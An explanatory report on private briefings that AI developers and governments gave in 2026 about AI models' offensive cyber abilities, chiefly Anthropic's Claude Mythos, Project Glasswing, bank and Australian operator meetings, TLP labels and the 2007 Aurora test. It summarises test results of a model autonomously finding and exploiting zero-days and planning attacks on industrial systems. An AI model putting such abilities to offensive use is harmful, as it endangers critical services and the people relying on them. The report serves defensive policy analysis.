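# Confidential briefings on AI capabilities for infrastructure operators and governments

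## What a capability briefing is

In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, met the organisations that run Australia's energy, water, telecommunications, health and transport networks. It warned them that attackers could use the most advanced AI to disrupt those services and urged them to prepare. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat*, the company did not mention Claude Mythos, its new model with unusual hacking ability, which was about to arrive.

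A capability briefing is a private warning from a developer or government about what an AI model can do, given to people who must prepare for it and often including a demonstration. The Australian meetings are a borderline case, because the operators heard about a class of models rather than a particular one. The audience can be large. Libatique writes in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* that before any Australian organisation had access to Mythos, Anthropic had briefed officials from the country's central bank and Treasury, along with 170 representatives of banks, grocery chains, transport operators and health services.

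Briefings also vary in format. In April 2026, OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the event was part of a week of briefings for federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of a House committee, according to a committee aide cited in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), an aide describes a live session in which members of Congress watched Mythos identify software flaws and reason through them.

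Some briefings are hard to distinguish from sales pitches. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that OpenAI began meeting security chiefs and executives of large US power companies in July 2026 to discuss grid security. At a September meeting, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained how OpenAI tries to prevent misuse of its models and raised the idea of a partnership on the company's cyber-defence programme. A utility has some reason to be sceptical of warnings from a company that is also offering a remedy, though the danger may still be real.

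The people who must prepare are mainly those who run critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would harm a whole society, such as power, water, banking, hospitals and telecommunications. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63, 1998) defines them as systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". An operator is a company or public body that runs one. In the US, most of these systems belong to private companies, so a federal agency that learns of a flaw in a pipeline's control software usually cannot fix it and has to reach the owner and persuade it to act. President Clinton's Executive Order 13010 (1996), as quoted in the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, states that because so much infrastructure is privately owned, "it is essential that the government and private sector work together".

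### How it differs from other warnings

Threat intelligence is information about actual attackers, their methods and their traces. In April 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned utilities that Iranian affiliates might attack the technology that controls their plants. In July CISA and its partner agencies warned that Russian hackers were targeting vulnerable networking devices in communications, energy and finance (both reported in S&P Global, 2026). A utility can act on such a warning by checking whether it owns the targeted equipment and searching its logs for signs of the intruder. A capability briefing gives it nothing to search for, because attackers may not have used the AI model it describes yet.

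In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability (a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use) reports it to the product's maker first and to the public later, usually after a fix exists. In between, those who know about the flaw keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The embargo matters most for a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, because users have no patch to install if an attacker learns of it.

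A model such as Mythos can prompt both kinds of warning. Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic reported its test results. In those tests, Mythos found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Each flaw calls for coordinated disclosure to the maker of the affected software. A capability briefing covers the model's ability to find such flaws without help, which remains after every maker has shipped its fix.

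People at a capability briefing get the developer's account of a model, whereas evaluators in pre-release testing get the model itself and can try things that the developer did not think of or would rather not show. As of April 2026, Anthropic had briefed CISA on Mythos, but the agency was not among the more than 40 organisations with access to the model, according to sources cited in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

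Existing procedures suit the older kinds of warning better. When CISA announced its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a voluntary guide to sharing information between companies and agencies, it listed incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems as the things to share, but did not mention capabilities. A model that works as its developer intended, but can also plan an attack on a water plant, is neither an incident nor a vulnerability in the usual sense.

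### Why a capability is harder to warn about than a flaw

A warning about a software flaw lapses once the maker writes a patch and users install it, but no single patch removes a capability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 roughly 50 organisations given access to the Mythos model through Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. If the makers fixed all of these, that code would have fewer flaws left to find, but the model would be just as able to search the next program.

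A developer also cannot be sure that deleting the model will withdraw the capability. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can copy them like any other file, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments can still restrain AI development. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Once other states know that such a model exists, its owner may have no way to prove to them that every copy is gone.

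A model that can plan attacks matters to every infrastructure operator, whereas a flaw in one brand of industrial controller matters only to the plants that use it. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a set objective. The tests included 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. A plan still has to be carried out, and the result is hard to check because Frenos did not name the models. The figures may also understate what the models can do, since the researchers used a fairly simple setup and one of Frenos's founders thought a better one would have helped the models more.

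An operator cannot protect itself from a threat this broad by securing only its own systems. A bank that has patched everything still needs electricity and telephones. On a related problem, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no single company can defend alone against weaknesses in the AI systems that US services already depend on, because those weaknesses extend across companies and sectors (ARI, 2026).

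Other developers may soon have capabilities similar to those of the developer that gives the warning. Anthropic said it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks.

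Both companies restrict access to their strongest cyber capabilities, but nobody can do the same for an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) links the fear that attacks will come sooner to the rapid improvement of such models. The Frenos results give that fear some support. The strongest foreign open-weight model produced a working plan in 36.2% of attempts, compared with 17.9% to 31.9% for three models that the researchers classed as frontier models and only 5.2% for the strongest American open-weight model. A model's general ranking is evidently a poor guide to whether it can produce such a plan.

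A developer can tell operators that their head start will end but can only guess when, because estimates of how quickly AI gets easier to build vary so widely. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a steady pace, it would fall by a factor of about 1.7 over six months on the lowest estimate and nearly 8 on the highest.

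### The safety case

A private warning has to do more good than harm, and the argument that it does so is a chain. An Anthropic official gave the short version to the reporters of Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), describing an opportunity to "give a shot in the arm to defense" after a long period in which attackers had the advantage. Spelled out, it has four steps:

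1. The developer knows about the capability before attackers have it.
2. The warning gives defenders a head start.
3. Defenders use the head start to make their systems harder to attack.
4. Attackers gain less from the warning than defenders do.

The case fails if any step fails, so it can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step held four times in five, independently of the others, the case would hold about two times in five.

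A developer is well placed to learn first what its own model can do, but not what other developers' models can do. It may not even know who has a copy of its own model, so it may believe it has a lead that it has already lost. In the spring of 2026, a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models, which means training a copy on the original's answers.

The head start is the time between when the right people hear the warning and when attackers get the capability. US officials tried to lengthen it in early 2026. Several developers seemed close to releasing powerful models, so the officials encouraged the developers and utility executives to talk to each other, Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global. The content of a warning also matters. The Australian operators, who did not hear about Mythos, had a reason to prepare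 but did not know how soon they needed to be ready.

Using the head start is probably the hardest part for anyone who runs physical equipment. Operators often cannot take a working plant offline to install a patch, and they depend on ageing machines whose vendors control the updates, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year gains little from a head start of a few months. Industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a test may interrupt service. Money is tight because regulators limit how much of the cost of new technology utilities can recover from their customers. Even operators who get the model itself must decide what to fix first. "When they get it, where do they start?" asked Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity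 official, in Nextgov/FCW.

The claim about attackers justifies keeping the briefing private. Knowing that a model can do something is useful to an attacker even without the method, and such secrets do leak. Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reports that in March 2026, while Anthropic was privately warning top US officials about Mythos, Fortune magazine obtained an unpublished blog post in which Anthropic described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities.

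If the developer was not first, the warning came late, or operators could not act on it, a briefing leaves operators roughly as well off as if they had heard nothing, apart from the time they spent. If attackers learned more from it than defenders did, operators are worse off than before. The developer could instead tell everybody at once, which would give every operator the head start, including those no one thought to invite. A private briefing is better than a public announcement only where the details that help defenders would also help attackers, and only until attackers have those details.

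### Rules on who may know

Several sets of rules limit who can receive a warning, and classification is the strictest. A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would harm national security, and the law then restricts who may see it. A reader must have a security clearance, which means the government has judged them fit to see material up to a given level, and must also have a need to know the particular matter.

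Classification routinely limits who can attend briefings in the power industry. In June 2025 the industry's coordinating council met its government counterpart at the US Department of Energy. The agenda, ESCC and EGCC's *Joint Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) & Energy Government Coordinating Council (EGCC)* (2025), begins with ninety minutes at the Secret level, followed by an hour at TS//SCI, which is Top Secret with access further limited to particular compartments of information. The unclassified joint meeting came afterward, so an executive without a clearance would have missed the whole morning. In 1998, PDD-63 ordered a study of how classification affects the "useful dissemination" of warnings.

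The same directive led to the US Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, through which firms, usually in the same sector, exchange warnings. It instructed officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure to set up a private centre that would gather reports of vulnerabilities, threats and intrusions, remove sensitive details and pass the rest on to industry and government. The private sector would decide the design. PDD-63 suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a possible model, and described a body with no regulatory or police role, presumably because firms are reluctant to report weaknesses to an agency that can punish them.

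The directive describes a single centre, but industry built one for each sector. The first began forming in 1999, according to Wikipedia's *Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. An existing coordinating centre took on the role for telecommunications in early 2000, according to a fact sheet by NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security. By January 2001 there were also centres for electric power and for banking and finance, and nineteen technology companies were announcing a fourth, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001). Some later centres are not organised by sector. For example, the Multi-State ISAC, with which OpenAI began a training pilot in September 2026, serves state and local governments.

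For information that no government has classified, security professionals use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that say how far a recipient may pass something on. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, maintains it and released version 2.0 in August 2022. Two reference articles, *System for classifying sensitive information* and doc.surf's *Traffic Light Protocol*, give the meanings of the labels:

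| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The named recipients only; in a meeting, only those present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Anyone in a particular community, by default that of cyber defenders, but not the public |
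| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright (called WHITE before version 2.0) |

The source of the information chooses the label. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission, a rule that has been in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* since version 1.0. A strict label can make a briefing useless. For example, a utility's security chief who watches a demonstration under RED is not allowed to describe it to the engineers who would have to act on it, unless the developer agrees. The label also sets no end date for confidentiality, so the developer and the recipients have to agree on an embargo separately.

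## The Claude Mythos briefings of 2026

Few of the people who gave or received the Mythos briefings have described them publicly. Officials and company spokespeople have confirmed most of the main meetings, but details of who attended and what they heard come largely from unnamed sources.

### Before the announcement

On 29 March 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that Anthropic was privately warning senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A company spokesperson later confirmed the briefings, but not that warning. According to heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, the spokesperson said Anthropic had briefed "senior officials across the U.S. government" on everything the model could do in attack and defence before any external release. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also confirmed that the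 Trump administration knew about the model, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

Most of the officials remain unidentified. An Anthropic official told Axios that CISA and the Commerce Department were among the agencies the company had briefed. The date of the first briefing is unknown but may have been well before 29 March. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it said many of its partners had been using it for several weeks. If officials did hear about Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, they must have heard by about mid-March.

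By the end of March, the model's name was public, as was Anthropic's expectation that a wave of similar models would outpace defenders. The draft blog post that Fortune obtained had leaked through human error and a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives by phone about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The only sources for the call are unnamed. CNBC first reported it, and Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) repeats CNBC's account. Anthropic declined to comment. The executives included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.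 heise adds Elon Musk of xAI, and reports that the group also discussed what to do if AI began to favour attackers.

It is unknown whether Amodei described Mythos to his competitors on the call. A week later, Anthropic's list of partners with access to the model included four of the other companies (Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) but not OpenAI or xAI.

### What Anthropic said the model could do

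On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones.

The company's researchers published the evidence the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). They compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next best. One test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. Each model tried to turn these flaws into exploits, meaning working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 exploits.

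Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash a model could cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos reached the fifth step on ten fully patched programs.

The researchers searched for unknown flaws by putting a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asking Mythos to find a vulnerability and letting it experiment. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack before going home and had a working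 one in the morning. For an operator, the low cost and the lack of expertise required are probably more worrying than any single flaw, because more people could mount such an attack.

Mythos could not exploit every flaw it found. For example, it failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from one another. Readers also could not verify much of the post, because over 99% of the flaws still had no patch and Anthropic withheld their details.

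### Project Glasswing

Alongside the announcement, Anthropic gave a chosen group access to the model under the name Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and none of them was mainly in the business of running a power grid, a water system or hospitals.

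Partners could use Mythos for defence. Anthropic expected this to include searching their own code and open-source code for flaws, testing compiled programs without seeing the source, and staging practice attacks on their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, by early July.

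Access made the warning much more useful to Glasswing partners, who could run the model on their own code and get reports of specific flaws to fix. A company that only hears that AI can find old flaws in its software still has to guess where they are.

Within the US government, CISA had been warned about Mythos but did not have access to it in April, while the National Security Agency was using it and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly evaluating it, according to Axios. Other agencies were negotiating access. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an unnamed official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using the model to "find friendly ears in the government".

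Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate because it needed allies in government. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence contracts, and the two were in court. Some of Anthropic's critics took its warning seriously anyway. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, said that people always have to ask whether Anthropic's warnings are a tactic, but told them to "take this seriously" (Fortune, 2026).

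### The meeting with the banks

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held a closed meeting at the Treasury with the heads of some of the largest US banks. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 1 May that the discussion was about Mythos and its implications for cybersecurity (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It is unclear whether Hassett or Bowman attended.

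Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites unnamed sources for the guest list, which included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the one bank on Anthropic's public list, could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

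It is unknown how much the bankers learned beyond what Anthropic published that day, or whether anyone showed them the model at work. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was an attack on a web browser that let a malicious site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

Several of these banks soon gained access to the model. The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were testing it within days, and heise adds Morgan Stanley. Unnamed sources said that the US government had asked the banks to use it to look for vulnerabilities. Smaller banks were at a disadvantage, and Bowman said that banks "of all sizes" had expressed concern about access.

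Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic said it first needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Both may be true, but Hassett's account suggests that officials would decide when the restriction ended, while Anthropic's suggests that the company would.

### Authorities abroad

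Canada's financial authorities reacted within days. On 10 April the Bank of Canada's resilience group for the financial sector met to discuss Mythos. Its members include the six largest domestic banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and the banking regulator, OSFI. A spokesperson for the finance minister confirmed the meeting. An unnamed source told The Star that executives had met to share information and views, not to respond to an active or imminent threat. It is not known whether Anthropic took part. OSFI said it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines, though it emailed company executives on 29 April, according to GDN Online. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said publicly that financial systems needed to "come to grips" with such models, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

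The British government had access to Mythos, and its AI Security Institute published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026) reported that in mid-April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI might make it easier to detect flaws in core computer systems, which criminals could then exploit. Later that month the Bank and the industry body UK Finance, which jointly chair a group on the sector's resilience, declared that financial services were "prepared", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Yet at the end of May, Bailey said that UK banks had still not worked out access to Mythos. The claim must therefore have rested on the banks' existing defences, since they had not been able to test their systems with the model.

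On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, issued a joint statement. They told firms to find and fix vulnerabilities faster, watch their suppliers and make sure their boards understood the risks, but set no new requirements. Three days later, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Bailey, who chairs the body, had asked for the briefing, according to KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*.

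Other authorities offered little beyond concern. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency expected "upheavals" in how people deal with vulnerabilities. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned that there was not yet a framework for governing such models, according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026).

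OpenAI took advantage of the gap by offering its own cyber model to nine large UK banks and to Japanese banks, and Japan accepted, as Cyber Daily's *Australian organisations to gain access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports. A bank without Mythos could therefore still get a strong model for defence, but several weeks after the first Glasswing partners got theirs.

### The Australian operators

Anthropic met with Australia's infrastructure operators before any of these foreign regulators reacted in public. The meetings happened during a visit that took Amodei to Canberra, around the time of a cooperation agreement that the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April. Anthropic warned the operators about AI-enabled attacks but did not mention Mythos.

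The Department of Home Affairs confirmed the meetings to Capital Brief and said that it was preparing additional briefings for owners and operators. The claim that Mythos was omitted comes from Capital Brief, and the reason for the omission is unknown. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its launch plans private until 7 April, although the name had already appeared in the press. A press leak is still a weaker basis for action than a statement from the developer. The contents of the department's own briefings are also unknown. On 23 April a spokesperson for the home affairs minister said only that the government was working with companies such as Anthropic to stay aware of new vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026).

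The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, published advice on 9 April and updated it on 30 April. ASD (2026) told organisations to patch promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet, build defences in layers and rehearse their response to an attack. Operators can do all of this without knowing which model prompted the advice. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Home Affairs went further, telling government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

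Even organisations that knew about Mythos got much the same advice. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) described the model to clients in detail, then recommended better patching, supplier checks, access controls and detection, and noted that none of these measures was new.

The operators could not set a deadline. A security chief who asks for emergency money, or for permission to shut down a plant early for maintenance, needs to explain why the request cannot wait until next year. "AI is getting better at hacking" is a weak reason because it was also true the year before. It is much stronger to say that a developer has a model that finds flaws in every major operating system and will announce it within days. The operators also could not request access to a model they had not heard about, or ask whether their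 software suppliers had it.

They also could not learn from tests of the model until outsiders had run them. ASD's update of 30 April drew on the British evaluation, in which Mythos often got stuck when a network had barriers between its parts, particularly between office computers and the technology that controls physical equipment. That finding is useful to a water company deciding what to do first.

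The omission probably did little damage on its own, because Anthropic announced Mythos within days and ASD issued its first advice two days later. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office, did name the model. It also explained Glasswing and was labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could pass it on. But it was dated 28 April, when any Australian operator could already read the same information in the news.

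*New AI Threat Looms but Australian Firms Don't Have Access* (Ziffer, 2026) reported that, as of 22 April, no Australian bank, power provider or infrastructure agency could yet test its systems with Mythos. A government spokesperson replied that much of the country's infrastructure relied on a handful of software providers, and that Glasswing was equipping them. It was reasonable to start with the vendors, since a fix from Microsoft protects every customer who installs it. But power companies and manufacturers also use specialised software from small suppliers, who would be among the last to get such tools. Alastair MacGibbon, a former national cybersecurity adviser, doubted that US companies would be working to protect Australia's water, electricity and banks.

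According to Cyber Daily, Anthropic briefed Australia's central bank, the Treasury and the 170 representatives of essential services whom Libatique describes on Mythos itself before offering access. The date of that briefing is unclear. If it was part of the early April visit, it contradicts Capital Brief's account. It more likely came later, because Information Age reports that Anthropic briefed government agencies in the weeks after the announcement.

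### From restricted access to general release

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well, and said that the new group covered them better. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Australia was included, but its four largest banks were still waiting, and none of the nearly 40 companies and agencies that Capital Brief contacted would confirm that it had access.

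On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the less restricted version. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that had.

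General release thus came at least 72 days after Anthropic's first private warning, counting from the Axios report of 29 March. The true figure is higher if officials heard in mid-March. Other groups had less time, or got less for it:

| Group | What it received | When | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior US officials | Private briefings on Mythos | By 29 March | At least 72 |
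| Australian operators | A warning that did not mention Mythos | Early April | More than 63 |
| First Glasswing partners | The model | By 7 April, many of them weeks earlier | At least 63 |
| Heads of the largest US banks | A warning about Mythos, with access for several banks soon after | 7 April | 63 |
| Canada's largest banks | A discussion of Mythos with regulators | 10 April | 60 |
| Second Glasswing group, including power and water | An offer of the model | 2 June | 7 |

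A power or water company in the second group therefore had access to Mythos, through the expanded programme, for at most a week before the public could use a similar model. These operators took the longest to patch their systems.

General release is only a rough measure of when attackers caught up. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep its strongest hacking abilities from the public, which would have given defenders more time. But ASD wrote on 30 April that researchers had already used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. That was 32 days after the first reported warning and more than a month before the power and water companies joined.

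On 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of launch partner Amazon, told Bessent he was worried that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The US government then barred foreigners from using the two models, and to comply, Anthropic shut them off for everyone. It began restoring access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

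## What is shown and what is held back

Anthropic's warnings in 2026 ranged from vague to very specific. It told Australian operators that attackers could use advanced AI against them, while the first Glasswing partners could run Mythos on their own code and read reports of particular flaws. A developer has several options between these two, which differ in how much they help defenders and attackers.

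### The ladder of content

A capability briefing can include up to six kinds of content:

| Content | What the recipient can do with it | What a leak would give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A general claim that a model can do something dangerous | Alert managers, ask questions and review basic defences | A reason to try the same thing |
| Test results | Judge how serious the danger is and which kinds of system it affects | An idea of which targets are worth the effort |
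| A live demonstration on a stand-in system | Convince the people who control the budget | Possibly the order of the steps, if someone records it |
| Named vulnerabilities in the recipient's own products | Fix, isolate or switch off the affected equipment | A way into every system that still has the flaw |
| Defensive measures | Start work, even without knowing the flaw | Usually little, unless a measure is so specific that it points to the flaw |
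| An estimate of when attackers will have the same ability | Set a deadline and decide what can wait | Little beyond how long defenders think they have |

A leak is most dangerous when it reveals named vulnerabilities that have no fix yet. General defensive advice and a time estimate are much safer to share, so the table's rows are not in order of increasing danger. An operator needs both the advice and the estimate to plan its work. A developer that shares only the demonstration for fear of leaks may frighten its audience without giving it anything to do.

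Test results are more useful than a bare claim, but the recipient still has to work out whether they apply to its own systems. Most of Anthropic's figures for Mythos came from browsers, operating systems and open-source projects, so a power station manager would have had to guess what they meant for plant equipment. In some fields a developer can prove that it has a result without revealing the method, but this makes the claim more credible without helping the recipient judge whether it applies. A demonstration is more relevant if the stand-in system resembles the recipient's equipment, but a recording of it would then also be more useful to an attacker.

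An operator usually cannot repair a flaw in a product it bought, so the developer has to tell the maker as well. Until the maker ships a fix, the operator can disconnect the product or restrict access to it.

Defensive instructions can reveal the weakness they address. In May 2008 Joseph Kelliher, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US power grid, told Congress that the usual process for setting grid standards would publicise both a vulnerability and its possible solutions before utilities could act (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security*, 2008). An attacker who sees an instruction to disable one function on one model of controller learns where to look. Advice to separate office computers from plant equipment reveals no such target, because security agencies already give it to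 everyone.

### The Aurora generator test

The closest precedent for privately showing operators a danger is the 2007 Aurora test. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrecked a generator to show that a hacker could do the same.

A generator has to spin in step with the grid it feeds, and reconnecting it out of step can damage it. Francis (2011) told customers of the transmission company ATC in *NERC Aurora Alert Update* that utilities had known this for years. The new worry was that someone could do this on purpose through a computer network.

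In March 2007 the researchers repeatedly opened the circuit breaker between a generator and the grid, then closed it while the two were out of step. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, the reconnections put heavy mechanical stress on the generator and eventually damaged it. The setup was fairly realistic because industry experts had planned the test, installed the generator as a utility would have, and checked the results, according to Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant and critic of the utilities, in Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*.

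#### What the operators heard

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had approached the nuclear power industry in February, apparently before the generator test. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's response, described the process at an October 2007 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009). DHS stressed that the matter was very sensitive but chose to label it "For Official Use Only", which restricts unclassified material, rather than classify it. Roxey thought classification would have made it difficult or impossible for private owners to fix the problem quickly.

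DHS also held an invitation-only meeting with utilities in March, according to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*. Over the next three months, teams from the nuclear and electricity industries worked with the laboratory's experts to write instructions for operators.

Most power companies got their advisory on 21 June 2007 from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that sets grid standards and also ran the electricity ISAC. It carried the same restrictive label and had three parts. One listed measures to take within 180 days, such as limiting remote access to protective equipment and training the staff who used it. Another covered longer-term work. The last described emergency steps, which companies were to plan but not carry out unless someone was exploiting the vulnerability. NERC could not force companies to follow the advisory.

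#### How many acted

The nuclear industry moved quickly. NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013), a list of records from the US nuclear regulator, includes a memo calling the chief nuclear officers of power reactors to a mandatory meeting on 13 June. The regulator then requested progress reports after 60 and 180 days, and the industry's technical team met plant representatives every week. Roxey told Congress that the country's 104 nuclear plants had completed all the work by 20 September. He probably meant the 60-day measures, since the later deadline was still three months away.

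It is much harder to say how many other power companies acted. At the October hearing, a NERC executive testified that about 75% of the transmission grid had taken or was taking the recommended steps, and called this hard data. NERC did not send out a survey until two days after the hearing, and its chief executive eventually told Congress that the testimony had been "inaccurate and misleading".

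The survey drew 105 responses on behalf of 133 companies and other entities. In 32 responses, the company said that none of the recommendations applied to it, often because its protective equipment could not be reached remotely. Among the rest, 60% of the applicable short- and mid-term measures were complete and 34% were in progress. These are percentages of measures rather than of companies, and "in progress" could mean that very little had been done. For security training, 35 respondents reported that they were still working on it and 28 that they had finished.

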